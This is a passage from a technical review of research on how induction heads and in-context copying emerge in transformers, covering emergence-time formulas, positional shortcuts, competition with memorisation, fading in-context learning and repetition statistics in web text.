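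An easy partial solution helps in this case, as it did in Reddy's network, which first learned to pick any label from the context. In the experiments by Edelman and colleagues, the partial solution was counting symbols, and it seemed to hinder learning, probably because it trains different things. Picking any label or character from the context trains the output step, which the finished circuit needs. Counting symbols, at least in the stripped-down model, also draws the first layer's attention to the current token, while the induction circuit needs that attention on the previous token.

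### How long recall takes to emerge

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues measured when the circuit emerges in *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), using a recall task. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens and ends with a query token, as in "Y I, A X, U R, Z Y, C A, Z". The model must answer Y, because Y followed Z earlier. The pairings change with every sequence, so the model can find the answer only in the context.

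Accuracy stayed low for a long time and then rose suddenly. Attention in both steps of the circuit sharpened at the same time. Defining emergence as the point where accuracy reaches 5%, the researchers found that the time to emergence closely followed a power law:

time = 0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

Doubling the vocabulary thus multiplies the time by about 1.7, while doubling the number of pairs, which also doubles the sequence length, multiplies it by about 4.8.

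The researchers explain the delay with a simpler task, in which the answer depends on one token out of T. Attention starts out even, so the relevant token gets only 1/T of it. The weights that turn this token into an answer learn slowly from such a diluted signal, and attention cannot improve until they have begun to work. After that, each improvement speeds up the other, which produces the sudden rise. The length of the initial plateau grows roughly in proportion to

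T√d / B

where d is the number of dimensions of each token's vector and B is the number of times the relevant token appears in the sequence.

In this formula, time grows in proportion to sequence length, much more slowly than in the recall task. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that growth is steeper in the recall task because an induction circuit has to learn two attention patterns together. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) support this with a proof that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, the time to emergence grows with the square of the number of pairs. With N pairs, an untrained first layer gives each label only a weak signal from its item, of order 1/N. The second layer also starts with its attention spread over all the pairs, so the training signal for matching is of order 1/N². The proof assumes that only three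 numbers in the network can change, one for each step of the circuit, but experiments that trained all the weights gave very similar learning curves. The steps also emerged in the order that Bietti and colleagues had suggested, with output first, then matching, then the previous-token head.

Zucchet and colleagues then added two forms of repetition to the recall data and tested the models on sequences without repetition. Within a sequence, they repeated the pair that contains the answer, which made the ability emerge up to four times sooner. By the formula above, repeating the relevant token B times has the same effect as shortening the sequence from T to T/B, which may explain the speed-up. Burstiness can therefore make an induction head form earlier even when memorising is not an alternative. Muşat and colleagues likewise suggest that burstiness shortens the effective context.

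Zucchet and colleagues made two tokens serve as the query more often than the rest across training examples. This sped up emergence by a factor of up to two. In the simpler task, the model learned to handle the frequent token early, which drew attention to the right position and so helped it learn the others. In the Omniglot experiments, a few very common classes instead encouraged memorising, but there a common character always had the same label. In the recall task, a common query has a new answer every time, so the model gets extra practice at looking things up and has no fixed answer to memorise.

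With too much repetition, models learned methods that failed on the test sequences. When the right pair appears several times and the others only once, choosing the most frequent answer works without any matching. Performance on the training data still improved faster with more repetition, so the training loss alone would not have revealed the problem. With heavy repetition, test accuracy sometimes began to recover late in training, probably because a few training sequences still contained the right pair only once.

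### Copying by position instead of content

Models can also find the right token by its position, if the training data allows it. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) studies sequences made of ℓ filler tokens, a trigger and its output, another ℓ filler tokens, and the trigger again. The model must predict the output that followed the first trigger. That output is always exactly in the middle of the sequence. For example, if ℓ is 3, it is at position 5 of 9. A model can therefore reach 100% accuracy in training by attending to the middle, without comparing any tokens. This positional shortcut fails when the two stretches of filler differ in length.

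If ℓ never changes, the shortcut requires only one link between positions, from 9 to 5 in this example. If ℓ varies, the shortcut requires a separate link for each length (9 to 5, 11 to 6, 13 to 7), and only sequences of that length strengthen each link. Matching the trigger's identity works at every length, so all sequences strengthen the same induction head. Varying ℓ therefore favours the induction head, even though the shortcut would still give perfect training accuracy.

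Kawata and colleagues measure this diversity with the max-sum ratio,

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

where q_ℓ is the share of sequences with filler length ℓ. R compares the strongest positional link with the total signal for the induction head. It is 1 if ℓ is always 3, and 0.27 if ℓ takes each value from 3 to 8 equally often. Longer distances lower it as well: for the six values from 13 to 18, R is 0.20. The division by ℓ reflects the weaker learning signal from longer sequences. In a simplified one-layer model, the researchers prove that an induction head wins if R is below a certain threshold, and that the shortcut makes the model fail on some unequal distances if R is above another.

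Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of different triggers in the data. Each sequence contains only one trigger, so adding more reduces each one's share of the training without reducing the training of the positional links. Data with many triggers therefore needs more varied or longer distances before the model learns an induction head instead of positional links. Bietti and colleagues likewise found that learning is slower when triggers vary between sequences. They also found that learning is faster with more triggers within one sequence, where each additional trigger gives the model more partners to predict.

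The proof covers only the choice between two ways of matching. The one-layer model receives each token's predecessor as part of its input, so it doesn't need to form a previous-token head, and the analysis follows a single large training step for each of its two weight matrices. Kawata and colleagues also trained an ordinary three-layer transformer with one trigger. More varied distances again improved accuracy on unequal distances and reduced the errors typical of the shortcut, though the transition was less sharp. The evidence that this larger model forms an induction head is indirect, because it comes from accuracy and types of error.

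The shortcut also exposes a weakness in the usual prefix-matching test. In a random sequence of 50 tokens shown twice, the token to attend to is always 49 places back. A head that always attended 49 places back would get a perfect score without matching anything. Such a head is unlikely in a model trained on ordinary text, where words repeat at many distances, but it is a real possibility if the training data contains blocks that always repeat at the same distance. The test should then vary the distance.

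### What these sequences leave out

Repetition is far more common in these sequences than in text, where many tokens are new to their context. With three symbols, at least 97 of every 100 tokens repeat an earlier one, so a model can benefit from counting pairs almost everywhere. Random chains also don't let an experimenter vary the frequency and reliability of repetition independently. Going from three symbols to ten makes repeats less frequent, but it also lowers the average chance that a symbol has the same successor twice from 0.5 to 0.18. The recall and trigger tasks fix reliability at 100%. Partly for this reason, other researchers have built Markov processes that imitate text more closely.

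Each sequence also follows one rule throughout, and in a Markov chain the next symbol depends only on the current one. A page of text mixes grammar, facts and topic, and the word after a name may change from one sentence to the next. Only the task by Bietti and colleagues combines general knowledge with pairs specific to one sequence, and its general knowledge consists of character pairs.

In the recall task without repetition, each added pair is one more distractor, but a longer stretch of text also contains more repeated names and phrases. The power law therefore does not show whether longer contexts delay induction heads in language models, and studies of text disagree. The exponents also depend on the training method. In their simpler task, Zucchet and colleagues found that replacing Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, with plain gradient descent delayed emergence by up to almost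 a hundredfold and made it more sensitive to sequence length.

The effect of model size may also differ between Markov chains and ordinary text. In the experiments by Park and colleagues, widening the model made direct estimation harder to obtain because the wider model memorised chains more readily. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that, among language models trained on the same text, larger models learned to continue repeated patterns sooner. Ordinary text contains far too many different contexts for a model to memorise them all, which may be why extra capacity did not have the same effect.

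## How memorised answers compete with copying

In many of these experiments, models copied from the context more readily when the training data was harder to memorise. More characters, several labels per character and more Markov chains all had this effect. The usual explanation is that a network learns only from its errors, so a memorised association that already predicts the answer leaves little error for the copying circuit to learn from.

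If a model gives the correct token probability p, the loss pushes that token's logit up with a strength of 1 − p. This push is 0.98 when p is 0.02, and falls to 0.01 once memorisation has raised p to 0.99. The copying circuit's weights get their training signal through the same prediction, so memorising the answer weakens that signal about a hundredfold.

### A race between two circuits

Nguyen and Reddy (2024) worked out the consequences for a small network in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. Each training sequence contains N items, each paired with one of two labels, and ends by repeating one of the items without its label. All items come from a fixed set of K, so the network can either memorise the labels or look them up in the sequence. Each item shares one vector with its label, so a single attention layer can look up the label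 without a previous-token head. The network therefore models copying, but not the full induction circuit.

Their analysis treats the output as the sum of a copied score, from attention, and a memorised score, from a feed-forward network, which processes one position at a time. Early in training, the copying part learns at a rate proportional to c/N, where c is the average probability that memory still gives to the wrong label. This starts at about ½ and falls towards zero as the network memorises. Copying emerges only if

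2 ∫ c dt > N √(2π) e^(−β₀)

The left side is the error that memory leaves, summed over all of training. β₀ is how sharply attention matches items at the start. If the network memorises all the labels too soon, the left side stops growing and copying never emerges. Copying doesn't slow memorising, at least at first, because it contributes almost nothing until it suddenly emerges.

In separate measurements, the left side grew in proportion to K^0.7. The number of items needed for the model to copy rather than memorise should therefore grow as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43, and the measured exponent was 1.41. With 100 items in the context, the threshold was about 10,000 items. Near the threshold, runs that differed only in their random start either learned to copy fairly early or never did. The feed-forward network could memorise as many as 50,000 items given enough time, so lack of capacity didn't decide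 the outcome.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* later tested the race between memorising and copying directly, using Markov chains. An induction head formed when the training data contained more than about 94 chains. Slowing only the first layer's learning to attend to the previous token roughly doubled this threshold. Telling the network which chain each sequence came from, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold tenfold. The first result suggests that the threshold doesn't depend only on how many chains the network can store, since slowing the induction circuit should not change that number. Faster memorising could also explain the higher threshold in Park and colleagues' wider models, which they had attributed to a greater capacity to memorise.

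### Rare tokens, changing partners and repeated pairs

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) calculated how the data affects the induction circuit's training signal. Their two-layer transformer has to complete a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the sequence. A share r of tokens is rare, and rare tokens change identity from one training sequence to the next, so the model can't memorise what follows them. Each common token has a usual partner, which the model can memorise, but in a share v of cases a different token follows, as when "Alan" is followed by "Baker" instead of "Turing".

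The gradient is the push that training gives to the weights. Once the model has memorised the usual partners, the average gradient of the induction circuit is

(r + (1 − r)v) × the gradient without memorisation

The factor equals 1 − (1 − r)(1 − v), the share of queries for which the memorised answer is wrong or missing. On all other queries, memory already gives the right token a probability near 1, so the induction circuit learns almost nothing from them.

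| Rare tokens (r) | Common tokens with a changed partner (v) | Queries that memory answers | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 81% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 45% | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10% | 0.90 |

Rarity and changing partners are interchangeable in this formula. Raising either from 0.1 to 0.5 almost triples the signal.

The theorem is mainly about when an induction head forms. Unless r and v are both zero, some error always remains for the circuit to learn from. With plain gradient descent, a constant factor of 0.19 would make the same learning take about five times as many steps. The delay could be smaller with Adam, which divides each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients and so would cancel part of the factor.

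Their other theorem covers burstiness. If the relevant pair occurs b times among many unrelated pairs, the induction circuit's gradient is b times as large, because each occurrence contributes equally to the gradient while the contributions from unrelated pairs cancel on average. The two effects multiply, so at r = v = 0.1, three occurrences raise the factor from 0.19 to 0.57, about as much as making half the tokens rare. The gradient is no longer proportional to b when the relevant pair fills a substantial part of the context.

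Burstiness has its effect here without memorisation, since the proof assumes that every token is rare. This agrees with the recall experiments by Zucchet and colleagues.

The theorems match the Omniglot experiments less closely. Chan and colleagues varied the share of sequences in which the query's character appeared in the context, whereas b is never below 1. Although Musat and colleagues describe v as within-class variation, it changes a token's partner and not its appearance, so the theorem doesn't cover the benefit of varied handwriting. In the Omniglot experiments, v corresponds to giving a character several possible labels.

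The proofs also assume an idealised network with only attention layers and fixed, orthogonal token vectors, in which training cannot change how each head transforms the content it copies. They assume that memorisation is already complete, the vocabulary is very large, and the gradients are averages over all possible data. The proof about memorisation also assumes that the query's usual partner never appears in unrelated pairs. With only 16 common tokens, as in the paper's simulation, it sometimes will, and adding more rare tokens doesn't remove the resulting error.

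The simulation supports the mechanism but hardly tests the theory's numerical predictions. In a run of 250 training steps, the memorised association grew first and levelled off before the induction circuit had developed much. The theory allows the weights to change in 28 ways, but only four of them grew appreciably: the three steps of the induction circuit and the memorised association. When only the three circuit steps were kept, the network completed 75% of rare pairs, compared with 77% for the whole network. When only two of the three were kept, it completed at most 5%.

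The memorised association alone answered 99% of common queries whose pair was missing from the context, but the whole network answered only 22%, presumably because copying overrode memory. However, this run used r = 0.9, v = 0 and b = 1, which give a predicted factor of 0.9, so there was little suppression to observe. The run does not show whether the delay follows the formula when most tokens are common, as they are in text.

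### In-context learning that fades

Copying can also develop before memorised answers do and then disappear. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained the Omniglot models for up to 50 million steps, about a hundred times as long as Chan and colleagues had. Every sequence was bursty, so copying could answer every query. In-context accuracy rose and then declined while the training loss kept falling, so the loss alone would not have revealed the decline.

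Several properties of the data and the model changed the height of the peak or the speed of the decline:

| Change | Peak of in-context accuracy | Decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More images per character (10 to 20) | higher | steeper |
| More characters (1,600 to 12,800) | higher | gentler |
| Zipf exponent of 1 instead of 0 | much later | gentle |
| Zipf exponent of 2 | never emerged | none |
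| Wider model | higher | gentler |
| Deeper model | no consistent effect | similar |

Adding characters helped more than adding images of each character. With the total held at 256,000 images, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more gently with 12,800 characters of 20 images each than with 1,600 characters of 160 images each, possibly because each character came up less often in training. But more characters and moderate skew only postponed the fading. When the researchers replaced the images with token vectors from Llama models, in-context learning peaked lower and faded sooner, though this dataset was also half the size.

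The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. At moderate strength it seemed to stop the fading, at least for the length of the runs, but the models then memorised little. Too strong a penalty brought the fading back. The penalty also helped when applied only to the feed-forward layers or only to the image encoder, but not when applied only to attention. Other research locates much of a transformer's stored knowledge in its feed-forward layers, so this suggests that in-context learning lasts longer when memorising is penalised.

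Nguyen and Reddy made copying fade in their small network by penalising the attention weights more heavily than the feed-forward weights. As the network slowly memorised the labels, copying reduced the loss less and less, until the reduction was smaller than the penalty on the weights that copying needed. This can't be the whole explanation, because Singh and colleagues saw copying fade without any penalty. They suspected that copying ends up slightly less accurate than memory, because attention never matches perfectly and so always leaves a small error that memorising can remove.

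*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning (2026)* explains fading without a race between circuits. On this account, training moves the model towards memorising from the start, but the model fits the simplest parts of the memorising solution first. These parts alone approximate the general solution, so the model generalises for a while, then loses this ability as it fits the rest. A race between circuits more easily explains the experiments with Markov chains, since slowing just one circuit changed the outcome.

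### Whether the heads disappear

The 2023 experiments measured only predictions, so they can't show whether the heads disappeared or the model stopped using them. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the fading in a network small enough to examine, with two attention layers of eight heads each. The context contained two labelled characters, one of which was always the same character as the query.

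In the strategy that replaced copying, the network used its memory only to choose between the labels in the context. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning. When the right label was missing from the context, the network was correct only 0.08% of the time, even after much longer training. To tell this strategy apart from copying, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context. Suppose character X had label 24 in training and character Y had 25, but the context now pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. When given X, a network that copies answers 25, while one that uses its memory answers 24. As training went on, the network switched from the copied answer to the remembered one.

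The second-layer heads barely changed during the switch. Replacing the second layer in earlier versions of the network with the one from the end of training made little difference to behaviour at any stage after the initial plateau. Freezing the first layer stopped the behaviour from changing. The first-layer heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, so a label's vector no longer recorded which character came before it. The second-layer heads now attended to the label that had been paired with the query in training, wherever it appeared.

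The previous-token heads disappeared, but the second-layer heads remained. They still copied a label from the context, but no longer by attending to the token after an earlier occurrence of the query. By the usual definition they were no longer induction heads, even though their own weights had hardly changed.

On Markov chains, the circuit broke in the second layer instead. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports that with more than 94 chains but fewer than an estimated 7,000, the network formed an induction head and later memorised the chains. The first layer kept attending to the previous symbol, but the second layer stopped matching and spread its attention over the whole sequence, which helped it recognise the chain. Because the induction head itself was lost, a prefix-matching test should detect the change. Above about 7,000 chains, the head would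 last indefinitely, because the network can't reliably store that many. That threshold is extrapolated from how long the head survived with fewer chains.

### When memorising helps copying

When Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels in every sequence, so that only copying could work, the small Omniglot network got stuck on a long plateau. It had quickly learned to copy when the labels were fixed. The competition account would not predict this, since by the formula above, conditions should be best for an induction head when memorised answers are useless. The plateau disappeared when the researchers gave the network a second layer taken from the end of an ordinary run.

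The two strategies shared that layer, so learning one also helped the network learn the other. In the network analysed by Musat and colleagues, the memorised association goes directly from the current token to the output and shares no part with the induction circuit. It can affect the circuit only by reducing the error left to train it. Whether memorising helps or hinders copying may therefore depend on which parts of the network it uses.

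Singh and colleagues trained another network on sequences that memory could answer and copying couldn't, then reused its second layer from different stages of training. Copying emerged only with second layers taken after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences. Layers taken earlier were not developed enough, and those taken later had probably become too specialised. When the whole network had fully learned the memory-based strategy, further training on ordinary bursty sequences never produced copying, as expected if the two strategies are in a race.

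They also found a way to make copying last. In their account, copying fades because it has to match the query to a different drawing of the same character, while memorisation links the query to a label that never changes. When the context contained the same drawing as the query, in-context learning emerged and showed no sign of fading, in both the small network and a 12-layer one. Bratulić and colleagues also found that exact copies help in-context learning emerge. Words in text normally recur as exact copies, so fading may be less of a risk for language models than the Omniglot results suggest.

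### Results that competition does not explain

Induction heads formed late on both Omniglot sequences with reassigned labels and freshly drawn Markov chains. Memorisation cannot explain these delays, because neither kind of data has fixed answers to memorise.

Nguyen and Reddy found another exception in their own network when they gave each context equal numbers of items with each of its two labels. Copying was still as useful, but many more runs failed to learn it, and the number of items needed rose sharply. In ordinary random contexts, one label is usually a little more common, and the query is slightly more likely to have that label. From this weak clue, the network learns to use the labels in the context before it can match items. Balancing the labels removes the clue. Reddy's network similarly became unreliable when every label appeared in every context.

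The theorem about memorisation also divides queries into those that memory answers almost perfectly and those it doesn't help with at all. Most words in text fall between the two, with a memorised probability for the next word that may be 0.001, 0.3 or 0.9. The training signal shrinks gradually as that probability rises, so the general argument still applies, but the factor is no longer a simple share of tokens. Using artificial sequences closer to text, Aoyama and colleagues found that when repetition was frequent and reliable, heads could form whether or not token frequencies were skewed. Skew mattered only when repetition was barely sufficient.

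## Repetition statistics in ordinary text

In most of the experiments so far, copying gave the right answer nearly every time it was possible. Copying is much less reliable in ordinary text. In chunks of 1,024 tokens of English web text, about 46% of tokens repeat an earlier token in the chunk, but only about 14% of those repeats are followed by the same token as before. Aoyama and colleagues trained small language models first on real text and then on generated text with controlled repetition rates, to find out how much repetition induction heads need and when they emerge.

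### Batch size, context size and repeated pairs

The first experiment used two-layer versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each had eight heads per layer and 50 million parameters, and read the same billion tokens of web text once. The researchers varied the batch size B, which is the number of text chunks the model processes before each weight update, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each chunk.

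They also varied the share of chunks that contained at least one repeated pair of tokens. They did this by selecting suitable chunks of real text, because adding or deleting pairs would have broken the syntax. Almost all chunks of 1,024 tokens contain a repeated pair, so the researchers judged a length of 64 tokens a good compromise.

For each model, they recorded the emergence point and the steepness of the rise in prefix-matching score that followed.

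| Change | Emergence, in updates | Emergence, in tokens | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | earlier | later | no clear effect |
| Longer contexts | earlier | later | steeper |
| More chunks with a repeated pair | no clear effect | no clear effect | steeper |

With a larger batch size or context size, induction heads form after fewer updates but more training tokens.

Larger batches also left the heads weaker at the end of training, probably because training ended too soon. With 512 chunks of 1,024 tokens per batch, a billion tokens provide only about 1,900 updates, and the heads began to emerge after about 800. With four chunks per batch, the same text provides about 244,000 updates.

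Models with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens never formed induction heads. Over 95% of chunks this short contain no repeated pair, so copying almost never helps. With 32 tokens, the heads were weak at best. Heads also failed to form when only 30% of chunks contained a repeated pair. The text, not the network, sets this minimum context size. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam reported that models easily learned induction on synthetic data with a context of four tokens.

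Aoyama and colleagues conclude that repetition affects how steeply the score rises but not when the rise begins. Their evidence for no effect on timing is weak. Models trained on more repetition tended to form heads earlier (a rank correlation of −0.64), but with only seven models, this could easily be chance (p = 0.12). In the recall experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, repetition clearly made the ability emerge sooner, and the seven-model result doesn't rule out the same effect in text.

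### A formula for the emergence point

Batch size and context size together predicted the number of tokens N that a model reads before its induction heads begin to emerge:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. For a batch of 16 chunks of 1,024 tokens, this gives

574,000 × 5.74 × 13.9 ≈ 46 million tokens

or about 2,800 updates. For a batch of 1,024 chunks of 2,048 tokens, it gives

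574,000 × 78.8 × 18.1 ≈ 820 million tokens

but only about 390 updates. Doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens by 55% and lowers the number of updates by 23%. Doubling the context size raises the number of tokens by 30% and lowers the number of updates by 35%.

The second example uses the settings of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published many early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 29 GPT-2 models of up to 350 million parameters and six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion. Repeating six of the configurations with new random starts changed the emergence points little, with standard deviations of about 2% to 16%.

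The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts overstates how well the formula fits, because both counts include B × C, the number of tokens per update, which the experimenters varied over several orders of magnitude. The formula still did well on a harder test, predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, where it explained between 77% and 93% of the variance.

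Model size had no detectable effect. However, every model above 350 million parameters was a Pythia model, and all six Pythia models had the same batch and context sizes. Their training text also differed from that of the other models, so the fit can't fully separate the effects of their data and their large batches. By contrast, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that larger language models learned to continue repeated patterns sooner.

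### Why reported formation times differ

Published formation times for language models range from tens of millions to tens of billions of tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, measured when induction heads formed while studying how well models predict human reading times. They noticed that changing the batch size moved the formation point, which led to the later experiments. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports a formation time for an ordinary baseline model. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined checkpoints of the open models Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token.

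| Source | Model | Reported time | What the time marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Survives the Reset* | baseline | 15–30 million words | rise of the strongest induction head |
| Aoyama and Wilcox | small GPT-2 models | about 64 million tokens | first checkpoint above a set score |
| Aoyama and Wilcox | Pythia | about 2 billion tokens | first checkpoint above a set score |
| Olsson and colleagues | models of up to 13 billion parameters | 2.5–5 billion tokens | sudden improvement in using earlier text |
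| Xu | Pythia 1B | about 6 billion tokens | first examined checkpoint with three strong heads |
| Xu | OLMoE | 20 billion tokens | first examined checkpoint with three strong heads |
| Xu | OLMo 1B | 23 billion tokens | first examined checkpoint with three strong heads |

Batch and context size account for much of the gap between small GPT-2 models and Pythia. Much of the remaining variation comes from differences in what counts as formation and in which checkpoints were available.

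Xu counted a head as strong if it attended to the correct token at least 50 times as much as to other positions on average. The main set of Pythia checkpoints has none between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, and over that gap the ratio for the head that was strongest at the end of training rose from 3.9 to 172. A separate check in the same paper includes a checkpoint at about 2.1 billion tokens, where the strongest head had already reached 125. At least one head had therefore passed the cut-off by then, in line with the 2 billion tokens that Aoyama and Wilcox found. The formula puts the start of the rise at 820 million tokens, which also fits, because the ratio for the eventual strongest head was still only 0.2 at 540 million tokens.

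The time for OLMoE is only an upper limit, because its earliest published checkpoint was saved after 20 billion tokens of training. OLMo is harder to explain. Its updates contain about 2 million tokens, as Pythia's do, so the formula predicts emergence before 1 billion tokens for any context of 1,024 tokens or more. Xu dates the first strong head to about 10 billion tokens, although another table in the paper lists one of the final three heads as present at 2 billion. OLMo had only three strong heads even at the end of training, so a three-head criterion is especially demanding for it. Its checkpoints start at 2 billion tokens, too late to show when the rise began.

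The formula does not fit the original 2022 models. They were trained on about 1 million tokens per update, in contexts of 8,192 tokens. With those values, the formula predicts that induction heads emerge after about 370 million tokens, but the window in which Olsson and colleagues reported them forming starts almost seven times later. The larger models had few snapshots, each taken after twice as many updates as the last, but this can't explain so large a gap. The 2022 models' contexts were four times longer than any used to fit the formula, and their architecture and training schedule also differed. The formula is therefore best treated as describing the models it was fitted to.

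### Heads that leave the circuit after it forms

A model can keep its induction circuit while replacing some of the heads in it. Xu took the heads that passed the cut-off at the first checkpoint where any did, and compared them with the heads that passed at the end of training. In each of the three models, only about a third of the heads that passed at either point passed at both.

In OLMo, heads joined the circuit later and none left. In OLMoE and Pythia, some of the strongest early heads lost the pattern. The two strongest heads at OLMoE's first checkpoint had ratios of 165 and 156, which later fell to 3 and 1. One Pythia head that was absent from the early circuit ended with a ratio of 113.

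To test whether the fading heads still mattered, Xu removed them and measured how often the model completed a repeated pair of random tokens. The fading heads in Pythia had become attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Removing them soon after they formed lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training made no difference.

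OLMoE's two strongest early heads had instead become duplicate-token heads, which attend to the previous copy of the current token. Removing one of them at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Such heads can be part of an induction circuit, as Olsson and colleagues suspected in GPT-2. A low induction score therefore doesn't prove that a head has stopped contributing to induction.

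Xu describes the ability as stable while the heads change, but the removal results cast some doubt on that. Removing heads soon after they formed lowered accuracy on the test by 10.2 points, so accuracy must have been higher then than its final level of about 4% to 5%. Each model also comes from a single training run, and other runs might lose or keep different heads.

### How much repetition is enough

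In their second experiment, Aoyama and colleagues controlled repetition token by token. They counted how often one token follows another in web text, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, and generated new sequences from these frequencies. The sequences resemble web text in their pairs of adjacent tokens but have no grammar or meaning beyond those pairs.

Each sequence had 64 tokens. The first half contained no repeats, so that there were different tokens to copy later. In the second half, a set repetition frequency P_A and repetition reliability P_B controlled whether each step repeated an earlier token and whether it repeated an earlier pair. The researchers trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9.

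Lowering either value far enough prevented induction heads from forming. A simple curve predicted the highest prefix-matching score in each model:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−4.299 × (0.472 ln P_A + 1.251 ln P_B + 2.322)))

Setting the score to 0.5 gives the boundary between data that produces strong heads and data that doesn't:

P_B = 0.156 × P_A^−0.378

If 90% of tokens are repeats, the boundary is at a reliability of 0.16. This agrees with the experiment, where no model formed heads at a reliability of 0.1, whatever the frequency. If 10% of tokens are repeats, the boundary is at 0.37, which fits less well because heads formed at 0.3, though not at 0.2. The transition was sharper in the experiment than in the curve, so the curve is only approximate near the boundary.

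Reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not when the two values were swapped, although a repeated pair is completed at 9% of positions in both cases. According to the fitted curve, frequency would have to rise about sixfold to make up for halving reliability.

Part of this difference comes from how much copying can reduce the loss. Suppose that the weights alone give the correct token a probability of 0.01. With a reliability of 0.9, adjusting the prediction reduces the loss by about 3.8 nats at each repeated token, or 0.38 nats per token of text when 10% of tokens are repeats. With a reliability of 0.1, the reduction is only about 0.14 nats at each repeated token, or 0.13 nats per token of text when 90% of tokens are repeats.

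This can't be the whole explanation. On the same assumption, a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 reduce loss by only about 0.08 nats per token, yet heads formed at those values. When 90% of tokens are repeats, a model can also improve its predictions by favouring any token already in the context. This requires no matching and may leave less for an induction head to add.

### Web text falls below the boundary

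Aoyama and colleagues also measured repetition in several text collections, so we can compare this boundary with real text. The table gives averages for the web text used in their first experiment and for the Pile, the mixed collection used to train Pythia. The last column shows the result of applying the boundary formula.

| Text | Chunk length | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability at the boundary |
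|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 16 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Web text | 64 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Web text | 1,024 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| The Pile | 64 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| The Pile | 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

Web text is below the boundary at all three lengths, yet models trained on chunks of 64 or 1,024 tokens did form induction heads. The generated sequences have no repeats in their first half, so the repeat frequency over the whole sequence is about half the set value. Correcting for this lowers the required reliability for 64-token web text from 0.30 to about 0.23, which is still far above the measured 0.07.

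A more likely reason is that averages hide the most useful repetition. In the generated sequences, every token has the same repetition rates. In real text, the word after "the" changes constantly, while the pieces of an unusual name almost always recur in the same order. An induction head can be worth forming for such names even if copying would fail for most other repeated tokens. Reliability also varied so much between 64-token chunks of web text that its standard deviation was larger than its average. Aoyama and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether uniform rates are a reasonable way to imitate language.

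The boundary therefore shows how frequency and reliability trade off in one kind of generated data, but we can't use it to predict whether a given collection of text will produce induction heads. Training on versions of the same text that have different repetition patterns but the same averages would test the explanation directly.

### Dependence between words, word categories and skew

The generated sequences in the second experiment also had properties of English other than repetition. In the third experiment, Aoyama and colleagues built artificial Markov chains with 10,000 tokens to separate three of these properties.

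The researchers varied three properties of the training data. The first was local dependency, meaning that the current token affects which token comes next. The second was the presence of categories, which are groups of tokens with similar successors, like nouns or verbs in English. The third was the overall frequency distribution of the tokens, which was uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian. Categories can't exist without local dependency, because all tokens then have the same successors, so there are nine possible combinations. The researchers trained models on each combination at three levels of repetition.

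| Data | Frequency 0.1, reliability 0.1 | Frequency 0.1, reliability 0.3 | Frequency 0.9, reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local dependency, categories, Zipfian | no heads | heads | heads |
| Other five with local dependency | no heads | no heads | heads |
| Three without local dependency | no heads | no heads | no heads |

Categories and a Zipfian distribution made a difference only in combination, and only in the middle column, which lies close to the boundary. Zipfian data without categories failed there, as did uniform and Gaussian data with categories.

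The evidence that a Zipfian distribution helps thus comes from a single combination near the boundary, where small differences between models matter most. The paper notes that earlier studies had also found skewed distributions important. But skew reduced in-context learning on the Omniglot task, so those results don't directly support this one.

In ordinary text, skew makes common tokens recur often within a context. This cannot explain the benefit of skew in the third experiment, because the program fixed the repetition rate whatever the distribution. Common tokens may instead have given the model early practice at looking things up, as in the recall experiments, but the experiment did not test this.

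Local dependency seems necessary for heads that pass the prefix-matching test, but not for copying. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that if the current token normally has no effect on the next, a model may not learn to use earlier tokens. With a frequency and reliability of 0.9, however, models trained on data without local dependency scored high on logit attribution and recall accuracy despite low prefix-matching scores, so they had evidently learned to complete repeated pairs. Copying was still useful because the program that imposes repetition makes earlier tokens informative even when the underlying chain does not. How these models copied without the usual attention pattern remains unexplained.

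### Longer contexts can help or hinder

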